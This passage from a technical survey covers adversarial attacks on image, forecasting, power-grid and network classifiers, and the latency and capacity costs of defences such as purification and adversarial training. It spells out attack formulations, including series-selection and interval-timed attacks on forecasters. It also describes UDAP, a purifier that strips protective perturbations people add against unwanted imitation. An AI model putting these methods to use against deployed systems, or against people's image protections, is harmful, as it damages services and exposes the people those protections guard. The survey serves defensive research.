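*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a picture influences the answer, instead of a diffusion model. An attack distorts these weights, and adding random noise to the attacked picture brings them closer to those of the clean picture. F3 therefore adjusts the attacked picture so that its attention matches that of a noisy copy. In a preliminary experiment, the team used the clean picture's attention as the target, which a real service would not have. The attack had cut the model's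 score on questions about pictures from 75.95 to 24.88, and the adjustment raised it to 45.89. Distorted attention is therefore part of the problem, but correcting it this way did not fully restore the score.

### Cleaning the photos that customise an image generator

Users can teach an image generator a new face or style by fine-tuning it on a few pictures. If someone has perturbed those pictures, the fine-tuned model produces distorted images. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, purify the pictures before fine-tuning.

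Their method, UDAP, relies on a test of how well Stable Diffusion can reproduce a picture. It compresses the picture, runs a deterministic sampler ten steps towards noise and ten steps back, and compares the result with the input. In one comparison, the average error was 0.004 for clean pictures and between 0.034 and 0.669 for perturbed ones. UDAP then adjusts the compressed picture z to reduce the error:

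min_z ‖D(R(z)) − x‖²

where x is the input picture, R the trip towards noise and back, and D the decoder that turns the result into a picture. Each round of adjustment needs about 20 network evaluations and a backward pass through them.

To test it, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four photos of each person using DreamBooth, a common customisation method. The table shows how closely the generated faces resembled the real person and how often software found no face. With clean photos, the similarity was 0.63 and the software found no face in 9% of the generated images.

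| Perturbation tool | Similarity: unpurified / DiffPure / UDAP | No face found: unpurified / DiffPure / UDAP |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 / 0.42 / 0.57 | 87% / 24% / 14% |
| MIST | 0.51 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 12% / 10% / 11% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 55% / 14% / 9% |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 59% / 46% / 22% |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 / 0.31 / 0.53 | 73% / 54% / 24% |

UDAP brings the similarity close to normal for three of the five tools and recovers much of it for the other two. It also worked when the perturbation came from a different version of Stable Diffusion. Anti-Diffusion and MetaCloak are meant to survive purification, but neither targets UDAP specifically. Someone who knew the method could look for perturbations that keep the reproduction error low.

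Zheng and colleagues point out that real collections mix clean and perturbed images, so treating every image alike wastes time. UDAP stops adjusting an image once its error falls to 0.004, the average for 1,000 clean images. On a set in which half the images were clean, this took three seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for a fixed 100 rounds. Three seconds allows only about 20 rounds, so most of the saving presumably comes from stopping early on clean images.

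Stopping early reduced quality slightly, from a similarity of 0.68 with the fixed 100 rounds to 0.63. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because raising it from 0.004 to 0.005 saved one more second but cut the similarity to 0.28. A fixed 50 rounds took eight seconds and gave a similarity of 0.22.

The team used eight Nvidia A6000 processors, so if all eight shared the work, three seconds per photo amounts to about 24 processor-seconds of computation. That hardly matters for a user with four photos, who has to wait for the fine-tuning anyway, and it doesn't slow the finished generator. It would be a large expense for a company that cleans millions of pictures.

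The developers of all five tools made them for protection, although Zheng and colleagues describe the perturbations as attacks that ruin customised models and waste computation. MIST helps artists stop others from imitating their paintings, and Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak help people stop strangers from generating pictures of them. The person running the purifier may therefore be misusing the pictures. Against MetaCloak, UDAP raised the likeness from 0.03 to 0.53, compared with 0.63 for unprotected photos.

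Artists also cannot change copies of a picture that others have already downloaded. Because operators can update a purifier whenever a new perturbation appears, the perturbation in those copies has to withstand every purifier developed later to keep protecting them.

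## Defending forecasting models

A purifier can alter a photo slightly without changing its label, but almost any change to a forecasting model's input changes the forecast. Researchers have mostly tried to protect forecasting models through training or added noise. The purifiers they have built for measurement data protect classifiers, and it is unclear how well those results carry over to forecasting.

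### How an attack moves a forecast

A forecasting model reads past observations and predicts the values that come next. An attack on it is a bounded change to those observations that moves the predicted values. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, write the attacker's choice as

δ* = argmin ‖E[χ(Y₁, …, Y_τ)] − t_adv‖², where ‖δ‖ ≤ η

Here δ is the perturbation added to the history x, and η is the perturbation budget. Y₁ to Y_τ are the predictions for the next τ time steps, computed from x + δ. The function χ selects the part of the forecast the attacker targets, such as its last value, and t_adv is the value the attacker wants there. Probabilistic forecasters output many possible futures, so E averages over them.

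Yoon and colleagues measure each change relative to the original reading. With 96 past readings, a budget of 0.6 lets the attacker change every reading by about 6%, or a single one by 60%.

The attacker can also leave the target series alone and alter others that the model reads alongside it. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, add two constraints to the formula: the perturbation must be zero on the target series, and it may touch at most κ other series. Checking every combination of series would take too long, so their attack uses a shortcut:

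1. Run projected gradient descent on all the series at once.
2. Add up the absolute changes to each series.
3. Keep the changes to the κ series with the largest totals, and undo the rest, including any changes to the target.

In a test on a model that forecasts the electricity use of ten customers together, an attack raised the error on one target customer by altering other customers' histories. Altering one history raised the error by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. A variant that learns which histories to alter, and draws them partly at random, more than tripled the error with about five. An operator who inspected only the target customer's history would find nothing wrong, but the other histories might look suspicious because the attack could change any reading by up to half of the largest past value.

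### Adding random noise

Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to the history many times, runs the forecaster on each noisy copy and combines the results. Like purification, it adds noise to the input, but it has no denoising step. Yoon and colleagues applied it to DeepAR, a standard probabilistic forecaster that already draws 100 possible futures for each forecast. With smoothing, each future starts from a different noisy history. If DeepAR normally processes the history once and reuses the result, smoothing takes about five times as much computation at their settings, but the 100 runs can be done in parallel.

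Smoothing provably limits how far a small perturbation can shift the forecast. If the smoothed forecast follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a small perturbation δ shifts its quantiles by at most about s‖δ‖/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.1, the average shift is at most about a fifth of s. Adding more noise tightens this limit but hides more of the history from the model.

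The guarantee for several series is much weaker. Liu, Park and colleagues prove that the probability of the forecast staying below any given level changes by at most √d · ‖δ‖/σ, where d is the number of series, ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's relative length and σ is the noise level. With ten series and their noise level of 0.1, this limit exceeds 1 once the relative length passes about 0.03. No probability can change by more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee against larger attacks, such as altering a single reading by half, which has a relative length of 0.5.

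A simpler defence adds random noise to the training data without searching for attacks. The table compares it with smoothing on DeepAR. Each cell gives the error as a percentage of the true values, first on clean data and then under an attack with a budget of 0.6.

| Data and predicted value | No defence | Smoothing | Noise in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, next value | 14.6 / 46.7 | 19.6 / 41.2 | 14.9 / 35.9 | 18.6 / 35.6 |
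| Electricity, next value | 7.1 / 47.2 | 6.6 / 47.4 | 6.9 / 23.9 | 6.5 / 24.1 |
| Exchange rates, 30th value | 3.6 / 16.4 | 4.3 / 14.2 | 2.2 / 3.5 | 2.3 / 3.1 |
| M4 daily series, 14th value | 6.2 / 24.7 | 6.5 / 20.9 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 5.5 / 8.5 |

Training with noise protected the forecaster better than smoothing did in every row of the table, mostly without raising the error on clean data. Smoothing raised the clean error on traffic by a third. The attack was computed with smoothing in place, using samples from the defended forecaster.

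The ranking of these defences can reverse when attacks are larger. When Yoon and colleagues raised the attack budget to 1.4 on the same traffic forecast, the error was 57.3% with no defence, 58.0% with noise in training and 49.2% with smoothing. Training with noise seems to help mainly when the attack is not much larger than the noise.

Another test used a single false reading that arrives after the model has made a forecast. On the M4 series, a reading twice the true value changed the rest of the forecast by 26.9%. Adding noise during training reduced the change to 9.7%. A version of smoothing that adds noise only to the newest values reduced it to 18.5%, but when the new reading was correct, it increased the shift in the forecast from 0.7% to 3.7%.

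### Training against a learned attacker

Liu, Park and colleagues train the forecaster against a second model that learns to attack it. In alternating steps, the attacker adjusts its perturbations to increase the expected squared error of the forecast, and the forecaster adjusts its parameters to make the true future more probable given the altered history. This is a form of adversarial training because it exposes the forecaster to altered inputs, unlike ordinary GAN training. The defender doesn't know which series an attacker will target or how many they can alter, so the training attacker may perturb any series and alters about five on average.

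The next table shows the results when the attack could alter every series except the targets. The score is the weighted quantile loss, which measures error across the whole range of predicted futures, and lower is better. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under attack.

| Data | No defence | Noise in training | Smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road occupancy | 0.228 / 0.464 | 0.157 / 0.406 | 0.153 / 0.424 | 0.184 / 0.197 |
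| Electricity | 0.285 / 0.828 | 0.229 / 0.841 | 0.218 / 0.833 | 0.215 / 0.750 |
| New York taxi rides | 1.214 / 2.561 | 1.214 / 2.553 | 1.257 / 2.542 | 1.045 / 2.237 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.165 / 0.628 | 0.087 / 0.436 | 0.080 / 0.445 | 0.233 / 0.219 |

Training against a learned attacker almost cancelled the attack's effect on forecasts of road occupancy and page views, but helped little with electricity and taxi rides. For page views, it also made forecasts from clean data 42% worse than the undefended model's. Random noise helped much less here than in the tests on DeepAR, probably because this attack could make far larger changes.

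The electricity result also depends on which score is used. When all nine other customers' histories were altered, the forecaster trained against a learned attacker had an average percentage error of 125%, compared with 101% for the undefended one. Both figures vary by more than 40 points either way, so the difference may be due to chance. Percentage error measures only the average forecast, so a forecaster can improve on quantile loss while its average forecast gets worse. Against the partly random attack on five series, the forecaster trained against a learned attacker was clearly ahead on both scores.

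### Choosing which road sensors to attack

A traffic network can have hundreds of sensors, and an attacker may reach any of them. In *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) found that forecasters trained with attacks on a random 10% of sensors, redrawn each time, were more robust than those trained with attacks on 80%, which overfitted. Training that always attacked the best-connected sensors also worked poorly, since real attackers can choose others.

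Their method, RDAT, trains a selector network to find the most damaging group of sensors:

1. The selector reads recent traffic data and picks sensors one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account, until it has a tenth of the network.
2. The training program adds random perturbations at those sensors and measures the forecast error.
3. It repeats the measurement for sensors picked by an existing rule of thumb. The selector's reward is the difference between the two errors.
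4. The selector learns to make high-reward picks more often, and the forecaster trains on stronger, gradient-based attacks at the chosen sensors.

The third step needs the comparison because the error falls as the forecaster becomes more robust. Without the comparison, a selector that kept making good picks would receive smaller and smaller rewards. At this stage, random perturbations substitute for a full attack, which would take more computation. Once the selector is trained, developers freeze it and use it to train the final forecaster.

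Because the attacked sensors keep changing, the forecaster can forget how to handle earlier ones. RDAT therefore uses the previous version of the forecaster as a teacher:

loss = MSE(F(x′), y) + 0.4 · MSE(F(x′), F_prev(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error, F the current forecaster, x′ the attacked history, y the true future and F_prev(x) the previous version's forecast from clean data. This made the results more consistent between training runs.

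Liu, Zhang and Liu tested RDAT on two Californian datasets. The attacker knew the model and could alter 20% of the sensors by up to half the data's range. The table gives the mean error across the network, in miles per hour for speed and vehicle counts for flow.

| Data and training | Clean | Random sensors attacked | Influential sensors attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 |
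| Speed, adversarial on random sensors | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| Speed, RDAT | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Flow, ordinary | 22.4 | 84.8 | 106.2 |
| Flow, adversarial on random sensors | 23.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Flow, RDAT | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

Plain adversarial training on random sensors provides almost all of the protection. It cuts the speed error under attack by more than 4 mph, and RDAT's selector and teacher together cut it by less than 0.2 mph more. On the flow data, RDAT's error on clean inputs is 9% higher than the undefended model's, a slightly larger increase than with plain adversarial training.

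The attack in this test was weak in that it took only five steps. Each was a fifth of the budget, so the attack needed all five to reach the limit and had none left to refine the result. Researchers have used 200 steps against image purifiers. The scores are also averages over the whole network, and such averages can hide large local errors, as they did in Zhang's tests.

### Foundation models for time series

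Developers now train large forecasting models on data from many fields, and operators use them on new time series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including road traffic, electricity, solar power and sales. The attacker could alter between a quarter and all of the last 128 readings.

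The table shows how much the attacks increased the forecast error, as a multiple of the clean error. A value of 1 means the error doubled. The gradient attack needs the model's parameters, and the query attack needs only its forecasts.

| Model | Gradient attack, range over datasets | Query attack, range over datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
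| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable. The query attack did more damage to TimeMoE than the gradient attack did on all eight datasets. An attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so TimeMoE's apparent robustness to the gradient attack is probably due to misleading gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest the cause is its design, which sends each input through only some parts of the network. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert inputs into discrete values, which blocks an ordinary gradient attack. An attack adapted to these two models or to TimeMoE might do much more damage. UniTS resisted the query attack best, which the team attributes to the model's training on several kinds of task.

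Comparisons between datasets are less reliable because the team set the largest permitted change in proportion to the variance of each series, which depends on the unit of measurement. Taken literally, this rule permits changes to electricity data in watts that are a thousand times larger, relative to the data's normal swings, than it permits for the same data in kilowatts.

Attackers could also steer these models towards a chosen forecast, such as a reversed trend or a gradual drift. Changing the overall shape worked better than changing a few points, and the most recent readings had the most influence. Longer histories improved clean forecasts but made attacks more damaging. When attackers could change half of the readings, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under the gradient attack more than sevenfold. Larger models were usually more vulnerable to gradient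 attacks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested no defences, but they recommend work on adversarial training, detection and guarantees. The cost of computing alone is unlikely to prevent adversarial training. The TimesFM model they tested has 200 million parameters, and developers have adversarially trained language models with billions of parameters for tens of dollars. But operators who use a ready-made forecaster often don't want to retrain it, so a separate purifier is attractive.

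### Attacks on live forecasts

A live forecaster receives new readings continuously and may keep only the last few days of them. *INTARG* tests an attacker who works under the same limit and alters less than 10% of the time steps. The target is a small neural network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. With each forecast, the system computes a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value with a given probability. The attacker tracks the width of recent intervals and attacks when the current one is among the widest.

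Wide intervals normally indicate low confidence, although the paper describes them as a sign of high confidence. The attack therefore happens when the forecast is least certain, often at peak demand.

On data from 25 houses in Texas, the error on the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times the error from an attack that ignores the intervals. The advantage was smaller with stronger attacks. In a test on one household, the ratio was 1.13. Some of the advantage may not come from the attack, since uncertain steps are harder to forecast even on clean data, and the comparison does not subtract the clean error on those steps.

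Timing the attack also made it harder to detect. With the weakest attack on the single household, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.369 to 0.165. A defence for this kind of service therefore has to work during peaks and sudden changes. A service that stores only a few days of data may have few such events to train a defence on.

### Purifying grid and network data

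Power companies use classifiers to identify events on the grid, such as the loss of a line or a generator. The classifiers use measurements from phasor measurement units, which are synchronised sensors that record voltage, current and frequency. *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (2024) shows how an attacker can tamper with these measurements. The attacker converts the signals into the features the classifier uses, shifts those features towards a wrong answer, and converts them back into signals that replace the real ones. The attacker repeats this until the classifier mislabels the event.

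*INTARG* cites a diffusion purifier by Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) that defends power grid event classifiers and takes real-time constraints into account. Phasor measurement units (PMUs), the sensors that supply the data, send 30 to 240 readings a second, or one every 4 to 33 milliseconds, according to *Real-time Anomaly Detection and Classification in Streaming PMU Data* (2019). The purifier can take longer than that if the classifier examines a longer stretch of data at once, but it has to keep up with the stream and leave operators enough time to prevent a failure from spreading.

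*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar defence for a classifier that separates malicious from harmless network traffic. A simple one-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 86% to 2%. After 44 steps of adding noise and 44 of removing it, accuracy was 78% on attacked traffic and 80% on clean traffic. The best accuracies against five kinds of attack ranged from about 74% to 81%.

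Relative to the size of the perturbation, the best amount of noise was similar to that for images. Merzouk and colleagues note that the noise's variance, about 0.03, roughly equals the size of the perturbation. The standard deviation, about 0.17, is the fairer comparison. It is five to six times the perturbation, close to DiffPure's ratio of about five on CIFAR-10. More noise damaged the data, and after 600 steps the classifier could no longer distinguish the two kinds of traffic.

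These accuracies are best read as upper limits, because the attacks targeted only the classifier and similar tests greatly overstated the robustness of image purifiers. Merzouk and colleagues also chose the number of steps that worked best on attacked data, which an operator could not do in advance. They report no running times but name computation as a main obstacle to checking live traffic. Their diffusion network has only about nine million parameters, so each step should take much less time than in an image purifier.

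### What changes when the output is a forecast

A purifier's errors change a classifier's label only if they push the input across the boundary between two labels. A forecaster has no such boundary, so the errors pass into the forecast even when nobody is attacking. DiffPure typically changes a colour value on ImageNet by about 14 levels out of 255. An error of the same relative size on a speed scale of 0 to 70 mph would be almost 4 mph, more than twice the normal error of the traffic forecaster in the RDAT tests. Some of these errors would cancel out across sensors and time steps, but a purifier for forecasts still has to be more precise than one for labels.

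Forecasts from several purified copies of an input rarely match exactly, so an operator can't combine them by majority vote, as with a classifier's labels, and would have to use the mean or median. The median limits the effect of a few bad purifications, but neither helps if purification shifts every copy in the same direction.

Real spikes are the hardest case, because a purifier moves unusual readings towards more probable ones. Suppose the speed on a road at a certain hour averages 65 mph with a standard deviation of 5, and the purifier adds noise with the same standard deviation before removing it. Even a perfect denoiser then moves each reading halfway to the average. A real slowdown to 50 mph becomes 57.5, and a jam at 30 becomes 47.5.

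Training the purifier on jams solves only part of the problem. If 1% of its training data come from jams at around 30 mph, a reading of 30 stays near 30, because a jam is by far the most likely explanation. A reading of 50 still rises to about 57, because it is more likely to be an unusually slow moment in normal traffic. The purifier therefore keeps the evidence of a full jam but removes signs that one is starting, which is when a forecast is most useful to drivers. The average error might barely reflect this, because jams rarely start, so developers need to measure the error on real spikes separately.

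Adding less noise during purification would preserve more of a real slowdown, but also more of an attack that imitates one, like Zhang's. A purifier that reads many sensors together could check for disagreement between neighbouring sensors, since real congestion usually affects them too. But Zhang's attacker also altered the neighbouring sensors, and the more of them an attacker controls, the more closely the readings resemble those of a real slowdown.

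## What the defences do to deadlines, capacity and reliability

The case against using these defences in real-time services rests on three premises:

1. The service has a deadline, and a late output loses most or all of its value.
2. The defence needs more time than the service has to spare, or more computing power than its processors can supply.
3. Nobody can cut that cost without giving up the protection.

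The argument fails for any service where one of these assumptions is false. The two defences need separate tests because adversarial training does most of its computation before launch, while purification does it on every request.

### Whether the service has a deadline

Whether a deadline exists depends only on the service, so it is the same for both defences. Driving, voice and chat services clearly have deadlines. A traffic forecast also has one, but with five minutes until the next readings, it hardly constrains anything.

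The damage from a late output depends on how the system responds to the delay. Gu and colleagues cite simulated driving tests in which an attack that slowed the perception software led to crashes in about 95% of cases. A car that stopped safely whenever its perception software ran late would lose time instead of crashing.

A service with a loose deadline may still lack the processing capacity to run a defence. Email can usually arrive a few seconds late, but Nasr and colleagues explain that running the most advanced malware scanners on every file would be impractical. They cite Cisco's report that it blocks nine million malicious emails an hour, or 2,500 a second. A defence that used a tenth of a second of processor time per message would keep 250 processors busy with those messages alone.

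### Whether the defence fits before the deadline

Let T be the normal time from request to output, p the time that purification adds, and D the time allowed. The service meets its deadline if

T + p ≤ D

An adversarially trained model of the same design has a p of zero and nearly the same T, so it meets its deadline whenever the undefended model would. Whether a model with a purifier meets its deadline depends on the service. The table compares three purification times from image tests with three time limits, ignoring T.

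| Purification time | 50 ms for driving perception | 2 s to a chat assistant's first token | 5 minutes between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one-step purifiers) | 2 times the limit | 5% of it | 0.03% of it |
| 1.08 s (NADD) | 22 times | 54% | 0.4% |
| 4.13 s (DiffPure) | 83 times | 2.1 times | 1.4% |

Huang and colleagues say that earlier purifiers are too slow for driving and manufacturing, and that their own, which takes 0.1 seconds, makes real-time purification feasible. That is fast enough for a chat assistant that accepts pictures, but in a car with a 50-millisecond limit, purification alone would take twice the time allowed.

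Purifying audio takes longer. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, published in October 2026, describes a defence for classifiers that recognise faked voices. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, light purification of one recording took 6 to 9 seconds and strong purification took 24 to 45 seconds. Both are longer than the 2.75 seconds after which a reply counts as late in the test of voice assistants described earlier.

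Published slowdowns usually describe the protected model alone, which overstates the effect on a service that also does other work. Gu and colleagues give a formula for the slowdown of a whole pipeline when one stage gets slower:

1 + f(A − 1)

In this formula, f is the stage's share of the normal time, and A is the factor by which the stage slows down. The formula holds if the stages run one after another and nothing else changes. Gu and colleagues wrote it for attacks, but it applies equally to a slow defence.

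Take a pipeline that normally needs 25 milliseconds, 5 of them for the model, so that f is 0.2. A 100-millisecond purifier in front of the model makes that stage 21 times as slow. The pipeline as a whole becomes 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 times as slow and takes 125 milliseconds, which is the same as T + p. It misses the deadline if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

With a 50-millisecond deadline, the threshold is 1 + (2 − 1)/0.2 = 6, so the model's stage can grow from 5 milliseconds to 30, which leaves 25 milliseconds for a purifier. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made the object tracker 454 times as slow but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times as slow. By the formula, the tracker normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time.

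Both T and p vary from request to request, so averages are not enough to check a reliability target. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) measures an input filter for language models called AdvGuard, which took 33 milliseconds on average but had a p99 of 99 milliseconds. Even if the p99 of the service and the p99 of the defence add up to no more than the deadline, up to 2% of answers could be late, because each part can exceed its own p99 1% of the time. To be sure that 99% of answers are on time, an operator can require each part to stay within its share of the deadline 99.5% of the time.

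Purifiers with a fixed number of steps have an advantage here over DiffCAP, whose running time depends on the picture. An attacker might find pictures that make DiffCAP slow, and Gu and colleagues advise treating any component whose running time depends on the input as a possible target.

### Capacity and queues

A service that meets its deadline in light traffic can still miss it in heavy traffic. Suppose a GPU handles requests one at a time and the model takes 5 milliseconds for each, so it can serve 200 requests a second. Adding a 100-millisecond purifier on the same GPU raises the time per request to 105 milliseconds and cuts capacity to about 9.5 requests a second.

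Queues form well before the service reaches that limit. If requests arrive at random moments, the average wait in front of the purifier is

ρp / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the time that the purifier is busy. At eight requests a second, ρ is 0.8 and the average wait is 0.2 seconds, which raises the mean time for purification from 0.1 seconds to 0.3. The next table gives the same calculation for other loads, counting only the purifier and the queue in front of it.

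| Requests per second | Share of time busy | Mean time | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.11 s | 0.24 s |
| 5 | 50% | 0.15 s | 0.43 s |
| 8 | 80% | 0.30 s | 1.1 s |
| 9 | 90% | 0.55 s | 2.3 s |

At nine requests a second, the slowest 1% wait so long that a chat assistant would miss a two-second limit before its model started. The purifier itself still takes only 0.1 seconds per request, so a developer who times it on an idle machine would see no problem.

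Measurements of AdvGuard show the same effect, although it filters inputs without purifying them. Its average delay of 33 milliseconds would take up less than 2% of a two-second limit. But it handled only 21.9 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for simpler filters, so an operator who switched from one of them to AdvGuard could need about 70% more machines for filtering.

Lower capacity also makes the service easier to bring down. In the example, an attacker needed about 200 requests a second to occupy the GPU without the purifier, but needs only ten ordinary requests a second with it. Even a modest increase in load can do damage when the service is near its limit. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that roughly doubled the demand on a cloud service and raised p99 latency for honest users to between 2.3 and 12.8 times its previous level.

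Limits on how much each user may send help against floods of requests, but they can also block legitimate ones. In a defence that Gu and colleagues describe, a limit on total traffic from users who had not logged in cut p99 latency during a flood from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but raised the share of those users' legitimate requests that the service rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

### What batching and extra processors can fix

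More GPUs restore capacity and shorten queues. In the example, two GPUs sharing eight requests a second would cut the mean purification time from 0.3 seconds to 0.13. Getting back to the original 200 requests a second takes 21 GPUs. Adding GPUs cannot bring the time below 0.1 seconds, because one purification takes that long even without a queue.

If a camera takes 30 frames a second, one GPU running the purifier from the example could process fewer than a third of them. Four GPUs taking turns could process them all, but each result would still arrive 105 milliseconds after its frame. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves more than three metres in that time.

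Batching, or processing several inputs together, is efficient on GPUs because a single small input leaves much of the hardware idle. Kassis and colleagues timed DiffPure on an Nvidia A100 with several copies of one picture in a batch. A batch of different pictures should take about as long, so the measurements can be used to estimate how batching affects capacity. The times cover only purification.

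| Pictures | Batch size | Time for the batch | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.29 s | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.54 s | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 26.53 s | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | 1 | about 7 s | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 8 | about 25 s | 0.32 |

The largest batch raises capacity 25-fold on the tiny CIFAR-10 images. ImageNet images use much more of the GPU, so a batch of eight, the largest that fitted in its 40 GB of memory, only about doubles capacity.

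Larger batches delay each answer, because the batch has to fill up and then every picture has to wait for the whole batch to be processed. At eight requests a second, the first picture in a batch of ten waits just over a second for the other nine. Batching therefore suits a service with heavy traffic and time to spare, such as a content filter for uploaded pictures, but it makes deadlines harder to meet in a car.

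### What a majority vote costs

A majority vote requires purifying each input several times, and the effect on latency and capacity depends on how busy the GPU is. An idle A100 takes only 24% longer to purify ten copies of a CIFAR-10 picture than one. On a busy GPU, the nine extra copies displace nine other users' pictures, so the vote cuts capacity to about a tenth.

The benefit grows slowly with the number of copies. Under the corrected attack by Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.16% with one copy, 39.45% with ten and 47.72% with 128. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 89.06% to 92.19%. Going from ten copies to 128 quadruples the delay and adds about eight points of robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues recommend ten copies for ordinary use and 64 to 128 where security matters more than delay. They saw little gain beyond 128.

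The copies in a vote don't depend on each other, so an operator with ten GPUs can run a ten-copy vote in little more time than one purification takes.

The service then has to wait for the slowest copy. If each GPU is late 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the ten is late 9.6% of the time. The operator can avoid most of this wait by answering as soon as six copies agree, since the other four can no longer change the result.

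### Whether the cost can come down

Single-step methods for classifiers and embedding attacks for language models have already reduced the compute needed for adversarial training of small models. The loss of accuracy from adversarial training has been harder to remove.

Nguyen and colleagues cut DiffPure's purification time by almost three quarters and lost no robustness in their tests, so speeding up a purifier does not always weaken it. But the resulting 1.08 seconds is still too slow for many services, and the purifiers that take 0.1 seconds have not been tested against equally strong attacks. Nobody has shown whether a purifier fast enough for driving can be robust.

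Some faster defences don't use a diffusion model. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that its filter-based defence takes 0.4 milliseconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory per ImageNet picture, compared with about 7 gigabytes for DiffPure. The difference matters on small devices such as the board used to test LightPure, which has 8 gigabytes. DiffPure would leave about one for the protected model and everything else. But a defence's speed is easier to confirm than its robustness, as the tests of CLIPure showed.

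Simple methods can also be slow on a car's hardware. *AdROD* (2026) measures the time that defences add to object detection in multiples of a unit, λ, which is about 14 milliseconds on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, judging by its frame rates. JPEG compression added 6.7λ, which would be 94 milliseconds on that board, because of its load on the main processor. A defence with an extra image network added 5.6λ, which would be 78 milliseconds. The paper's own defence was too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. It ran at 5.4 frames a second with ten models working continuously, and at 13.9 in a version that adjusts how much it runs.

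### Answers that change and parts that fail

A service is also unreliable if it gives different answers to the same input. DiffPure can cause this even with clean images, because it draws new random numbers on each run. Engineers investigating a complaint may then be unable to reproduce the error unless the service recorded the random seed.

A majority vote makes answers more consistent, but not fully repeatable. Fixing the seed makes them repeatable, but helps an attacker who learns it. An operator could instead compute the seed from a secret key and the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same answer and outsiders cannot predict the random numbers. An attacker could still get new random numbers by changing one colour value by one level, so this method helps honest users and engineers more than it hinders attackers.

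A purifier also adds a point of failure. If the service needs both the model and the purifier, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the service works 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime doubles, from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5.

The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the purifier is down or overloaded. If the service passes inputs on uncleaned, an attacker can flood the purifier and then send adversarial examples past it. If the service refuses inputs, flooding the purifier is enough to take the service offline. Gu and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker can deliberately trigger refusals in systems that decline to answer when they cannot verify an input.

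### What adversarial training costs instead

An adversarially trained model adds no component, no queue and no randomness. Its costs are lost accuracy and repeated releases.

If a reliability target requires a correct answer on time, wrong answers count against it as much as late ones. Suppose a service answers 99.5% of requests on time and gets 99% of those answers right, so that 98.5% of requests succeed. If adversarial training lowers the accuracy to 97%, as it did for the private copy of Gmail's Magika, only 96.5% succeed. A purifier that didn't affect accuracy would have to make another 2% of answers late to cause the same loss.

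Retraining also takes staff time. Each new version, like the one OpenAI released for its browser assistant, can introduce new mistakes, so the developer has to test accuracy, refusals and robustness again. To be 95% confident that a serious error occurs in fewer than one request in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without one.

Purification avoids part of this work because, as Nie and colleagues point out, developers can train the purifier independently of the model it protects. A company with several image models could therefore put the same purifier in front of all of them. It would still have to test each model with the purifier, and retest them all whenever the purifier changed.

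### When the attack is on the deadline

The comparison so far assumes that the undefended service meets its deadlines. Under an availability attack it may miss them, and a defence can then save more time than it takes.

In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained object detectors against attacks that flood them with phantom objects. Their training uses the detector's objectness loss (its error in judging whether part of a picture contains an object) as a proxy for the slowdown, and focuses particularly on the background. On an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, the attacked detector ran at 13 frames a second without this training and 43 with it. The time per frame fell from about 77 milliseconds to 23, enough to keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera again.

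Gu and colleagues describe a similar result for early-exit networks, which stop computing once a prediction reaches a set confidence. An attack kept the network running to layer 11.5 on average. Adversarial training brought this back to the normal level, between 6.1 and 6.4, but lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points.

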